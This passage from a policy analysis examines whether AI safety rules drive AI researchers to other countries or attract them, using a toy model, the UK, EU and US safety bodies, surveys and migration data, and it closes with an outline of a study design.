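- **Researchers can do AI work remotely more easily than work in other emerging fields.** Someone could leave the country and keep talking to the same colleagues. Heninger replies that a government can apply its law according to where researchers live or where the work happens. Companies' own behaviour is perhaps a better reply, since they would hardly compete for some of the most sought-after offices in San Francisco and London if video calls were a full substitute.
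- **A finished AI system is software, which is easy to send abroad.** This helps foreign companies catch up without acquiring the people who built it. Heninger himself thinks that rules prevent invention more easily than they prevent spread.
- **Simple economic models suggest that powerful AI would bring enormous gains to whoever adopts it.** Governments would then pay a lot to host the research. Heninger answers that policymakers don't know this and have only heard it from people with a project to promote. That was a better answer in 2023. By 2025 AI companies were raising $211 billion a year, half of all venture capital in the world, according to TechBriefly.

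He adds that AI is in some ways easier to regulate, because training needs expensive hardware and only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work at some stages of its supply chain.

I think the more serious difficulty is that AI already has several clusters. Heninger may be right that a government can't easily build a new cluster like San Francisco's, but departing researchers could go to London or Beijing, which already have much of what they need. His claim then depends on how far the leading cluster is ahead of the others.

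### A small model of staying and leaving

A simple model with invented numbers shows why the size of the lead matters. Suppose the field has only two places, home and abroad, and a researcher gains 100*n* a year from being in a place with a share *n* of the field. Moving costs her the equivalent of 20 a year, and a rule at home costs her *c* a year.

If she stays she gets 100*n* − *c*. If she leaves she gets 100(1 − *n*) − 20. She therefore stays as long as

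*c* < 100(2*n* − 1) + 20.

Researchers will accept a burden of up to 80 units from a rule when 80 percent of the field is in their country, but only up to 40 when 60 percent is. A rule that imposes a burden of 50 on each researcher therefore drives nobody out of the first country and everybody out of the second.

So network effects let a leading country adopt moderate rules without losing researchers. A disclosure duty that reduced the value of staying by 2 or 3 would drive nobody away in either case. Even a fairly heavy rule would not make researchers leave if the country's lead were large enough.

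The same effects make losses sudden. Each percentage point of the field that leaves lowers the limit by 2, which gives everyone else more reason to follow. With a rule that costs 50, the tipping point is a home share of 65 percent. Suppose a country's share falls from 80 percent to 66 because a rival trains more researchers. Nobody has left because of the rule, so a government that watched only departures would conclude that it was harmless, but if the share fell another two points, everyone would leave.

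Repealing the rule wouldn't bring the researchers back. Once the whole field is abroad, a researcher who came home alone would give up 100 a year and pay 20 to move. The government would have to offer her more than 120, even though the rule that drove her out cost her only 50.

The model's result depends heavily on its assumption that people decide one at a time. In the country with 80 percent of the field and a rule that lowers each researcher's payoff by 50, each researcher gets 30 by staying. Each would get 80 if they all left together, but they stay because nobody wants to leave first.

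A company can solve that problem by moving as a group. If it employed 30 percent of the field and another 20 percent were already abroad, its move would bring the share abroad to 50 percent. Each employee would get 50, less 20 for the move, which equals what they get by staying. A slightly larger company, or two companies acting together, would do better to leave, and the rest of the field would then follow. A few executives might make the decision, but they would still have to persuade their staff to come, and their government might try to stop them.

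A rule also doesn't burden everyone equally. Take the country with 80 percent of the field again, and suppose the rule's burden is 90 for the 30 percent of its researchers who train the largest models and 30 for everyone else. The average burden is 48, slightly less than before, but the researchers who train the largest models now leave because 90 is above the limit of 80. The home share falls to 56 percent and the limit to 32. Everyone else stays because 30 is just under the new limit, but at 35 they would have left too. A government could therefore lose its most affected researchers under a rule that looks tolerable on average, which is close to the selection effect Belrose predicted.

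Some of the model's other simplifications make clusters look harder to leave than they are. In the model, a researcher benefits four times as much from being in a place with 80 percent of the field as from being in one with 20 percent, whereas Moretti's estimate implies that the researcher would produce only about a tenth more patents there. Remote work would narrow the gap further. People may also leave because they expect others to, before enough have left to make moving worthwhile.

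The model has only two places, so it understates the limit for a country whose rivals are divided. With several foreign clusters, a researcher compares home with the best of them, so the limit becomes 100 times the gap between home's share and that cluster's share, plus 20. With the American and Chinese shares of NeurIPS authors given earlier, the limit for the United States would have been 68 in 2019 and 34 in 2022. The units are invented, and many researchers in America would never consider moving to China. But if the model is roughly right about how clusters work, the United States had much less room for burdensome rules in 2022 than in 2019.

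### Countries without a cluster

A country with 5 percent of the field has the opposite problem. Its limit in the two-place model is −70, so a researcher would leave even if the country had no rules. The government would have to give her 70 a year to keep her, and 110 to attract a similar researcher from abroad, so scrapping a rule that burdens researchers by 5 would barely help.

*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) describes how technology companies in richer countries offer higher salaries and better resources, so organisations elsewhere struggle to keep local talent or recruit from abroad. The companies that hire these people then raise more money and attract more talent. Even in London, British startups face some of this pressure as American companies expand there, Constantin (2026) reports in *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why*.

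Early leads also tend to last. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues studied 29 disruptive technologies of the past two decades and found that the places that pioneered them kept a long-lasting advantage, according to Brookings' *Building AI cities*. Brookings' *AI seems everywhere but regional readiness is uneven* goes further, saying such advantages soon become "impregnable". China's rapid rise among NeurIPS authors suggests that this claim is too strong, at least for a very large country. The model also leaves out many people's preference for living where they grew up, and DeepSeek could draw heavily on researchers who had never left China.

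Smaller countries can't count on training that many people. They might do better to attract a whole team, since its members bring some of their network with them. DeepMind's move to King's Cross shows how much can grow around one employer. Smaller countries could also specialise, because what matters to a researcher is a country's share of the people who do work like hers. A country with 5 percent of all AI research could still have a third of the world's specialists in testing frontier models.

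## The case that a safety regime attracts researchers

Britain has tried to specialise in that kind of work. Its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models and studies how to make them safer, has more than 100 technical staff, some of whom turned down much better-paid jobs to join. These hires are the best evidence so far that a safety regime can attract researchers as well as drive them away.

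A regime could attract people through four channels:

- jobs in public bodies
- grants and computing resources for researchers who work elsewhere
- private jobs for evaluators and auditors, which companies create because a law obliges them to test their models
- the appeal of a country or employer that takes safety seriously

Britain funds public jobs and grants in AI safety but has no statute on frontier models. Its success in attracting researchers is therefore evidence about the effect of public funding, not of regulation, and another country could copy the approach without passing any rules.

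This evidence is about real safety regimes, unlike the patents and office leases in the case for network effects. But most of it comes from the public bodies themselves or from journalists who interviewed people who joined them, and neither counts people who turned down a job.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the institute in November 2023, after the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told him how fast their systems were improving. The government has since backed it with £360 million, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report in The Star.

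The AI Security Institute hired quickly. In less than three months it recruited people with more than 50 years of combined experience at frontier laboratories, according to CFG's *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, a think-tank commentary. That could mean ten people with five years each. An early, undated notice from the institute mentions over 30 technical staff. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports about 90 in August 2025, out of around 250 employees. In July 2026 the institute said it had "over 100". The technical team therefore roughly tripled by August 2025 and then grew slowly, unless "over 100" understates its size.

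Many of the AI Security Institute's leaders came from the companies whose models it tests. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, left Google DeepMind to join. Jade Leung led a team at OpenAI before becoming the institute's chief technology officer. She became its vice-chair in September 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Other leaders came from universities and GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

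Recruits also get early access to models that most researchers outside the companies can't study. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, the institute was the only government body outside the United States that could test it. But companies don't tell the institute how they train their best models, so a researcher who wants to study that training still has to work for a company.

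### Grants and computing

The Alignment Project, the institute's grant programme for research on making AI systems behave as intended, announced its first 60 projects in February 2026. By then, the government and its partners had raised £27 million for it. If all of that went to those projects, the average grant would be £450,000, which could pay a few researchers for about a year.

Demand for such money appears strong. *Our 2025 year in review*, which Beaumont (2025) wrote as the institute's director, reported that its funding programmes attracted thousands of proposals. This suggests that many people would do more safety research if somebody paid for it. It's weaker evidence about migration, because academics apply for many grants and can often spend them without leaving their universities. A grant may still keep someone in Britain who would otherwise have taken a job in California, but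 we can't tell that from the number of proposals.

Access to computing may have more influence on where people work, since few universities can afford the hardware for frontier research. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will be an early test. The government is giving it £100 million, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, a copy of the government's announcement. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million more, mostly in computing, model credits and technical support. The lab is meant to recruit from industry, as the institute has done. But researchers who come for these resources will depend on the two companies' willingness to keep supplying most of them.

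### The institute and Google DeepMind

The institute could have added to London's AI cluster but can't have created it, because DeepMind was in King's Cross seven years before the institute existed and has a British workforce roughly eight times the size of the institute's. When Semafor credited DeepMind with London's rise as a safety centre, it did not mention the institute.

Knowing where the institute's recruits came from would help to separate the two effects. Irving left DeepMind for the institute, which shows that a public body can draw a senior researcher out of a laboratory, but his move probably didn't increase the number of researchers in Britain. Xander Davies is a clearer gain, because he is an American who studied at Harvard and chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. He now leads its red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses. DeepMind's presence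 doesn't easily explain his choice, because San Francisco has more laboratories than London.

Davies is only one example, and reporters look for people like him. The share of technical staff who moved to Britain for the job would be far more informative. The institute says its staff come from around the world, but that could include people who already lived in London.

There is little evidence that companies or safety groups came to London because of the institute. OpenAI gave other reasons for putting its research hub there. The institute tests OpenAI's models, but it can report flaws to the company's San Francisco office as easily as to its London one, so OpenAI has no obvious need to be nearby.

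DeepMind's presence in London probably makes the institute's recruitment easier, because someone who takes a public job there for two years can expect to find a job at an AI lab in the city afterwards. If so, a government that copied the institute in a city without AI labs would attract fewer people for the same money.

### Brussels and Washington

The European Union's AI Office in Brussels enforces the AI Act. Since August 2026, it has been able to demand access to frontier models and fine companies that break the rules. If strict rules were enough to attract safety researchers, the office should have had little trouble finding them.

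| Body | Funding | Staff | Power over companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year | About 250 in August 2025; over 100 technical staff by July 2026 | None |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million at the start | Over 140 in mid-2026, over 40 of them in its safety unit | Access to models; fines |
| US centre (CAISSI) | $10 million a year | Small, with several departures | None of its own |

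The British budget figure comes from Mint's opinion article *AI oversight*, and the European staffing figures come from Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

The Office has in fact struggled to hire. About a year after it opened, it still had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. Euronews (2025) describes the adviser's main task as testing general-purpose models, so this was hardly a minor vacancy. Transformer found several causes:

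- Advertised salaries ran from $55,000 to $120,000. EU staff pay very little tax on them, but the British institute can offer more.
- Hiring took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited.
- Only EU citizens could apply, and there was pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. The British institute can consider nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs.
- European AI experts who stayed in Europe preferred cities such as London, Paris and Amsterdam to Brussels.

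Around September 2025, the Office had more than 125 staff and planned to add 35 by year-end. It seems to have reached that total around August 2026, when Forkast put its headcount at roughly 165. Much of that staff handles other parts of the AI Act. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted only 36 people in the unit that would evaluate frontier models. Eight think tanks have asked for 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech summary of their letter.

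The Office could promise newcomers little. A European Commission recruitment notice (2026) offered one-year contracts in Brussels, renewable for up to six years in total. A researcher with a family might reasonably hesitate to move countries on those terms. The notice stayed open until September 8, more than a month after the enforcement powers began.

The Office has still hired some strong people, including Jan Brauner from Oxford, Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the British institute. In 2025, at least two of its staff left the Office, with its strict law, for the British institute, which has no regulatory power. Three moves between the two bodies are too few to settle the question, and low pay and slow hiring may hide some enthusiasm for the law. But the European experience shows that a strict law isn't enough to fill a safety unit.

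The United States shows how a safety body can weaken when its government loses interest in it. The US AI Safety Institute initially competed well for talent, and hired Paul Christiano as its head of AI safety within months. The Trump administration then dropped "safety" from its name, and the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presented the new centre as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". In 2025 Lawfare described the centre's capacity as reduced.

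In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the centre. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the department replaced him before he had finished joining. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

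Burns's case matters most because an experienced researcher was willing to take the job and the government turned him away, so a shortage of candidates can't explain that vacancy. The other departures are harder to interpret because the centre's mission, budget and leadership were all in trouble at once. A change of director needn't stop an institute from recruiting, since the British institute has also changed directors in the past year and still had the money and political support to hire.

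### Jobs that rules create

Safety rules could attract evaluators and auditors most directly. If a law requires a company to test its models, the company must hire testers or pay an outside firm.

These jobs could outnumber the public ones, on a rough calculation. If each of the six companies at the December White House meeting spent $25 million a year on testing, as Alexander guessed, and each evaluator cost $500,000, together they could employ 300 evaluators, about three times the British institute's technical staff. The cost per evaluator is invented, however. Companies also already do some of this testing, so laws that mostly require existing practice will create fewer new jobs than this.

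These jobs also don't have to be in the country that passed the law. By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Their employees can run the tests and write the reports in San Francisco, so Europe's rules may create safety jobs in California, where the models and the people who built them already are. Illinois will face the same problem on a smaller scale when its audit requirement begins in 2028.

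If a government required local auditors but few people in the country knew how to examine a frontier model, the audits would be slow or poor, and companies would have a better reason to complain about the rule. Auditing firms would also compete with the regulator for specialists, probably by offering private-sector salaries. A country that required audits before building up its own testing body might therefore make its regulator harder to staff.

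### What AI company employees want

Researchers may care about safety rules for reasons other than the jobs those rules create. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, when it launched in July 2026. The letter is evidence that not everyone who builds AI resents restraints on its pace. If some of the people a restrictive rule would affect also want the pace managed, fewer of them should leave because of it than Belrose's argument suggests.

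But signing is much easier than emigrating, because signatories can keep their salaries, colleagues and homes. They may also want every company to slow down together, which no single country can bring about. An employee with that view has little reason to move to a country that has slowed down alone, because the work she fears would continue without her. She might even oppose a national pause while supporting an international one.

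The number of signatures also doesn't show how many signatories train models, how many already work on safety, or what share of the workforce they represent. Still, even a small response would matter to public bodies this small. If 2 percent of the first 1,100 signatories took government jobs, that would be 22 people, about half the size of the EU's safety unit.

Records of people changing employer would be better evidence than a letter, but the available records rarely include motives. The employment profiles that Li and colleagues used show when someone left one company for another, but not whether they left because they objected to its safety practices or because they had a better offer. Named examples such as Irving and Davies show that some people choose public-sector safety work, but not how many others considered it and stayed where they were.

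The larger flow of researchers may be towards the companies. *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Frazier and Chandar, 2026) describes friends and colleagues leaving university posts, including at Stanford, for AI laboratories. Frazier and Chandar stayed in academia, and they worry that society will lose the expertise it needs to govern AI. They note that laboratory staff can use models months before the public can. OpenAI says its median researcher now gets 3.1 days' worth of work from AI agents for each day of human labour. As that advantage grows, a researcher who leaves a company gives up some of her ability to do research as well as her pay.

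An employer can appeal to cautious researchers without government help. On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was delaying the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. Someone who wants to build powerful AI carefully might see that as a reason to join Anthropic, and would then work in San Francisco regardless of what London offered.

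Britain is now making a similar appeal as a country. On the same day, Prime Minister Andy Burnham made controlling AI the main aim of Britain's year leading the G20. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says that the institute will publish details of new international standards. Researchers who want to influence governments may find this more attractive than a slightly higher salary, but the announcement is too recent to have affected the institute's headcount.

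### Competing with laboratory pay

The institute pays its staff, apart from senior leaders, at most £145,000 a year, or about $195,000. Technical workers at top AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars. Some recruits have given up several million to join, and The Star reports that people call the job a government "tour of duty".

Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, made an unusually large financial sacrifice when he sold his early investment in Anthropic after joining, to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and by May 2026 was heading for perhaps $900 billion. He gave up less than that roughly 225-fold increase implies, because early investors' shares are diluted as a company issues new stock. His choice shows strong commitment, but few researchers could afford to do the same.

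The government can't match the companies' pay, but it could narrow the gap. If all 100 technical staff earned the maximum, salaries would cost £14.5 million, or 22 percent of the institute's yearly budget. Paying each a million dollars would cost about £74 million, more than the whole budget. Doubling the maximum to £290,000 would add at most £14.5 million. The government promised the institute another £120 million in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, so a rise of that size looks affordable if ministers will pay specialists far more than other officials.

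Higher pay wouldn't necessarily bring in better recruits. Low pay discourages people who don't care much about the work, which may benefit a testing body. But it also discourages people with debts or children, and favours those who have already made money in industry.

The pay gap may matter more for keeping people than for hiring them. If technical staff stay for two years on average, an institute with 100 of them must hire 50 a year to stay the same size, and many recruits will leave soon after learning the job. Slow growth since August 2025 would fit this pattern, but also a limited budget.

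### Whether the country gains anyone

A public body can fill every post without increasing the number of researchers in the country. Suppose the institute hires ten people. Five come from laboratories in Britain, two from British universities and two from abroad, and one would otherwise have left for California. Its headcount rises by ten, but Britain has only three more AI researchers than it would have had.

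The laboratories will probably replace the five researchers they lost. If they recruit all the replacements abroad, the national gain rises to eight. If they hire from British universities, it stays at three and the universities have fewer people to teach the next generation. An institute that hires from international employers in its own city may therefore bring people into the country indirectly.

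The country may also gain safety research without gaining researchers. When an engineer in Britain switches from making models more capable to testing them, more of the country's AI work goes to safety. The shift is smaller when the new tester already studied safety at DeepMind, and whether she would have done more good by staying there is a separate question.

A country can lose some of these gains when researchers leave government for jobs abroad. A graduate who spends two years testing models for the British government becomes more valuable to AI laboratories worldwide. If she then joins one in London, the institute has helped build the local cluster. But if she moves to San Francisco, British taxpayers have paid to train a researcher who now works abroad, although she may take more careful habits with her.

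## What surveys and migration records show about why AI researchers move

AI rules may be a small part of what decides whether a tester trained in London later moves to San Francisco, alongside everything else she wants from a job and a country. Most of the available data measure other causes, mainly visas, pay and career prospects, so they are indirect evidence about the effect of AI rules. But they show how researchers responded when a government made their lives harder, which is a rough guide to how they might respond to a safety rule.

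### What researchers said in 2019

In one survey, *Skilled and Mobile*, Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues (2021) asked researchers directly why they move, but before any of today's frontier AI laws existed. In September and October 2019, they contacted 3,030 people with papers at the AI conferences NeurIPS or ICML. Only 524 (17 percent) completed the survey, including 209 who lived in the United States and 21 in China. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to be academics, and their work had less impact by the usual citation measure. The results therefore underrepresent company researchers, whom a restrictive rule would affect most.

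Survey respondents named the countries they had more than a 25 percent chance of moving to within three years. Among those living outside each country, 58 percent named the United States, 35 percent the United Kingdom, 28 percent Canada and 25 percent Switzerland. *The Immigration Preferences of Top AI Researchers*, a companion report by Zwetsloot, Zhang and colleagues (2021), puts China at 10 percent. About half of those with a first degree from China were considering China, compared with around 5 percent of everyone else.

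They also asked what mattered when people considered a move:

| Factor | Share who called it important |
|---|---|
| Professional opportunities and environment | 91% |
| Lifestyle and culture | 79% |
| Political climate of the destination | 66% |
| Friends and family there | 60% |
| Ease of immigration, or incentives to come | 47% |
| Immigration difficulties where they live now | 24% |

Respondents could tick multiple factors, so the ranking shows how many people care about each one but tells us little about how much they care. Immigration ranks low partly because citizens don't need visas. Among people in the United States who had taken their first degree elsewhere, 40 percent ticked current immigration difficulties. Of all US residents in the survey, 69 percent called visa problems a serious obstacle to AI research in the country, compared with 44 percent of British residents.

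The list didn't include AI regulation. The closest option was "political climate", which could cover anything from elections to censorship. A separate question about obstacles to good AI research offered seven answers, mostly about money, staff and visas, and none about AI regulation. Respondents could have written it in under "other", but in 2019 there were no frontier AI laws. We therefore can't infer from their answers that researchers are indifferent to such laws.

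If professional opportunities matter to nearly everyone, as the 91 percent figure suggests, a rule probably affects migration mainly by changing what work is available. A pause would change that far more than a disclosure law would.

Stated plans also tend to exceed actual moves. About 63 percent of the American residents named at least one country they had more than a 25 percent chance of moving to. If they judged their chances correctly, at least 16 percent of all those surveyed would have left within three years. Zwetsloot and colleagues also cite a 2012 survey of *Nature* readers, in which more than 60 percent expected the best work in biology and physics to come from China by 2020, but only 8 percent said they would move there. A survey in which researchers threaten to leave over a safety rule would probably overstate departures too.

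### Established researchers mostly stayed

Records of where people work show less movement. Of the 100 Chinese-origin researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed, 87 stayed at American institutions. Forty-one of them worked at companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts.

These people had many reasons to leave. From 2018, American officials restricted student visas and discussed banning Chinese students. Prosecutors indicted several Chinese researchers in cases that often collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 percent felt racially profiled by the government. Yet Sheehan and Zhuang put the long-run stay rate for Chinese doctoral students at around 90 percent, so 87 out of 100 staying is close to normal. Several years of unfriendly policy seem to have driven out few established AI researchers, perhaps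 because visa trouble matters less to people who already have permanent residence or a tenured job.

The ten who went to Chinese institutions were unusually influential. Yang Zhilin and one other each founded a company, two took leading roles at large technology companies, and five became professors at top Chinese universities.

Recruiters have since counted more than 30 senior researchers who left the United States for China within twelve months, up from fewer than ten the year before, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Η επιστροφή κορυφαίων επιστημόνων AI στην Κίνα ανατρέπει τις ισορροπίες* (2026). They include Wu Yonghui, who left Google DeepMind for TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI for Tencent. The returnees cited pay, how quickly Chinese industry puts AI to use, and American immigration rules. The reporter adds that regulatory obstacles often slow AI development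 in the United States, but doesn't attribute that view to the researchers.

In Mint's *China’s best and brightest tech talent is going back to China*, returnees say it was harder to reach leadership roles in America as Chinese people, and some wanted more professional freedom. A Beijing headhunter flew to California as soon as Meta announced that it would lay off 10 percent of its staff, and some of his clients let him match or exceed American salaries. Zhu Song-Chun, who returned to China in 2020 after 28 years away, told a friend that China had given him resources he could never get in the United States, according to *归国者* ("Returnees") in Singapore's Business Times.

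People who take a senior job at Tencent may flatter their new employer and country when they explain why, but they have no obvious reason to hide a grievance about American safety rules. The absence of such a grievance is therefore some evidence that the rules didn't drive them away. The evidence is weak, because Wu and Yao moved before SB 53 took effect and the law would have changed little about their work.

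The recruiters' count is also small compared with the number who stayed. If the sample described below is representative, the 2025 NeurIPS conference had roughly 3,100 authors who took their first degree in China and worked in the United States. Thirty people would be about 1 percent of them. Recruiters who place returnees also benefit from the impression that returning to China is common.

### The larger change is among newcomers

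In September 2026 Carnegie China, the Carnegie Endowment's Asian centre, published a new edition of the talent tracker, based on the 2025 conference. Its shares are the newest with named authors and a published method. The table combines figures from the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* with more detailed ones from Segye Ilbo's *최상위 AI 인재들, 美보다 中 많이 선택…韓 4위 부상*, a Korean news report on it.

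| NeurIPS authors | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Working in China | 27% | 41% |
| With a Chinese first degree, working in China | 57% | 69% |
| With a Chinese first degree, working in the United States | 32% | 21% |

The conference has grown again, accepting 5,823 papers in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2022. If the number of authors grew at the same rate, the number in the United States rose by about 60 percent, even though the top two rows seem to show many researchers leaving. China gained mostly by training more researchers and keeping a larger fraction of them.

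The comparison has weaknesses. Carnegie's figures for 2022 differ slightly from the 42 and 28 percent that Sheehan and Zhuang give for the same conference. The new sample covers only the 10,280 authors whose education and career Carnegie could trace with the help of AI tools, and people with fuller public profiles may differ from the rest. American companies may also be publishing less. Google, Microsoft and Meta were all among the ten leading institutions in 2022, but only Google was in 2025. Researchers who stop publishing because their employers want secrecy drop out of the American count even if they haven't moved.

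Even so, the shift among Chinese graduates is too large to dismiss, and other data show a similar trend. The Economist found that 12 percent of Chinese AI researchers with foreign graduate degrees had returned to China in 2019 and 28 percent in 2025, as The Business Times reports. This is compatible with the 87 who stayed, because Sheehan and Zhuang followed people who already had a place in America, while The Economist compared authors at two conferences. Many in the later group finished their degrees after relations had worsened.

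Hoover Institution analysts looked at 356 authors of seven DeepSeek papers and found that most of those who had trained in the United States had returned to China. This is weaker evidence about why researchers move than it seems, because anyone who works for DeepSeek is likely to be in China, so the sample overrepresents people who returned. Most of the 356 had never worked or studied abroad, so American policy could hardly have driven them away, although it may have discouraged some of them from coming.

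In the simple model of staying and leaving, the new shares would cut the burden American researchers will tolerate from 34 units to 13. But real researchers still behave as if America were further ahead than that. For every researcher with an American first degree who works in China, 30 with Chinese first degrees work in the United States, down from 46 in 2022. Counting authors evidently leaves out much of what draws people to a country.

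### Visas as a test of how researchers respond to policy

The record suggests that government policy has a weak effect on researchers who are already settled and a stronger one on those deciding where to begin, which is some reason to worry about safety rules. According to Carnegie, more Chinese graduates now stay in China, probably because its AI industry offers more jobs and tighter visa rules have made it harder to enter the United States. Among engineers at Tsinghua University in Beijing, the share applying to American institutions fell from 50 percent before 2020 to 20 percent in 2026, according to InfoCom.

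Visas are an imperfect stand-in for safety rules, however, because a researcher who can't get a visa has no choice, while one who dislikes a licensing law can still put up with it. The fall in arrivals includes both people who couldn't get visas and people whom government policy discouraged from coming, and only the second group is evidence of how researchers would react to a safety regime. Older evidence suggests that ordinary motives compete with this discouragement. Zwetsloot and colleagues describe a survey of people with AI doctorates from American universities. Among those who chose to leave the country, 58 percent called job opportunities highly relevant and 57 percent family and friends, while 33 percent named the immigration system.

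Policies since 2025 are harder to judge. *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has made it more difficult for companies to hire foreign researchers, but the 2025 conference came too early to capture much of the effect. The conference data also can't separate the effect of higher visa costs from that of research funding cuts, because both reached the same universities at about the same time. Funding cuts might resemble a restrictive safety rule more closely than visa costs do, since they change what researchers can do in their jobs without affecting their right to live in the country. Measuring the effect of the cuts would require comparing researchers who lost grants with similar researchers in the same department who kept them.

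China, by contrast, has introduced a visa for scientists and offered large research grants over the past two years, but has attracted few foreigners. In Carnegie's sample, 118 of the 4,174 authors working in China (less than 3 percent) had taken their first degree elsewhere. Some of these incentives were new when the 2025 authors wrote their papers, so the share may rise. For now, China's results suggest that governments may need to offer researchers more than a welcoming policy, as Britain's institute did with an unusual job.

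China's figures for people who stay also need some caution, because its government discourages leading AI staff from travelling to the United States, and some who remain might have preferred to leave.

### Europe before and after the AI Act

The European Union is the best place to look for an effect of AI rules because it has had a broad law, the AI Act, since August 2024, with duties for makers of general-purpose models added a year later. If the Act were driving researchers away, Europe's share of AI researchers should have fallen, and more of those trained there should be working elsewhere.

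The conference data show no such fall. Carnegie found Europe slightly more attractive as a place to work in 2025 than in 2022, although it did worse on most other measures, including its share of authors' first degrees, which fell from 7.2 to 6.4 percent. Europe therefore trained a smaller share of the field but kept its position as a workplace, which is nearly the reverse of a brain drain. ETH Zurich and Oxford dropped out of the top institutions, but neither Switzerland nor Britain is in the EU, so the Act is not domestic law in either country. Chinese and Korean universities also rose quickly, and an institution can lose its place in a ranking to faster-rising ones without losing any staff.

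Broader employment records support this. interface's *talent in talent out*, a European study of AI workers, uses public professional profiles collected by Revelio Labs up to September 2025. It reports that retention is improving, with Germany, Finland and Switzerland all increasing their share of locally trained AI professionals. Switzerland is outside the EU, so something other than the AI Act probably explains the German and Finnish gains. Any damage the Act did to retention wasn't enough to cancel them.

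Europe loses many researchers. In 2025, only 60 percent of authors with European first degrees still worked in Europe, while 89 percent of those with American first degrees still worked in the United States. But a figure for one year can't show whether losses grew after the Act, and many researchers in Europe were open to moving abroad long before it. In the 2019 survey, only 23 percent of respondents living in Germany and 21 percent in France had no likely destination abroad, compared with 37 percent in the United States.

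So there is no sign that the outflow increased, but the test is weak. Most of the data end within weeks of when the duties for model makers began, and the Commission could not fine those companies until August 2026. Many European AI researchers work at universities, where the Act changes little, and a company that leaves Europe must still comply if it wants European customers. The evidence counts against the claim that passing a broad AI law is enough by itself to drive researchers away, but it doesn't show what would happen if the EU forbade a training run.

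### Pay, capital and computing power

In CNA's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race*, Kelvin Sun, co-founder of the talent-data company DINQ, listed "compensation, compute, and research freedom" when asked what moves the best researchers. He thinks money gets people to join, while computing power and impact get them to stay.

AI researchers used to earn much more in America than in China, but that is no longer reliably true. Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, who co-wrote the talent study, thinks Chinese salaries are now fairly close to those in Silicon Valley, according to InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026). This is probably truer of a few senior people than of the field as a whole. A postdoctoral researcher in Singapore told the newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, cited by The Business Times, that Chinese technology companies had offered 2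 to 3 million yuan a year, roughly $300,000 to $430,000, for technical management jobs. That is good money for someone leaving university, but far below the offers of up to $100 million that Meta has made to its most wanted recruits, according to Mint.

The United States, and especially the Bay Area, still has an advantage in capital and computing power, which helps explain why so many Chinese researchers stayed through years of visa trouble. That advantage can't be decisive for everyone, since senior people now leave for China, which can't freely buy the best chips. Some of them may get more computing power by moving, because the chief scientist of a Chinese company can direct far more of it than one of many senior researchers at Google. Others move for reasons other than computing power. Will Wang left Apple in 2018 and later founded a smart-glasses company in Shenzhen, where he could find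 hardware engineers and suppliers. He told CNA that he would have needed to be in Silicon Valley to lead in AI.

These rival causes give reason to doubt that light safety rules will visibly affect migration. If testing and paperwork add 1 or 2 percent to the cost of training a model, a recruiter allowed to match any salary will have a much larger effect.

A pause or a limit on training runs works by taking away computing power and research freedom, two of the three things Sun lists as keeping top researchers in place. If Sun is right, a country that imposed such a rule when others did not would give them a strong reason to leave. This is an inference from one recruiter's opinion and the general pattern of moves, but it bears more directly on how a restrictive rule works than anything in the visa data.

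### How to measure the effect of a safety rule

Several of these causes changed between early 2025 and late 2026, when Chinese companies raised their offers, the US government tightened immigration rules, Meta cut staff and California's SB 53 took effect. If more researchers left California in 2026, a count of departures couldn't show which of these changes was responsible.

A better study would need a rule that applies where people work and affects some researchers much more than others, such as a licence for large training runs. Economists could compare departures among researchers who train large models with departures among other AI researchers in the same country, before and after the rule. Departures in the second group would reflect changes that affected both groups, such as a new visa fee. The same comparison in a country without the rule would help identify changes that affect large-model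 researchers everywhere, such as higher pay offers from foreign companies.

With invented yearly departure rates, it would look like this:

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains large models, country with the rule | 4% | 9% | +5 |
| Other AI researchers, country with the rule | 4% | 6% | +2 |
| Trains large models, country without the rule | 4% | 5% | +1 |
| Other AI researchers, country without the rule | 4% | 4% | 0 |

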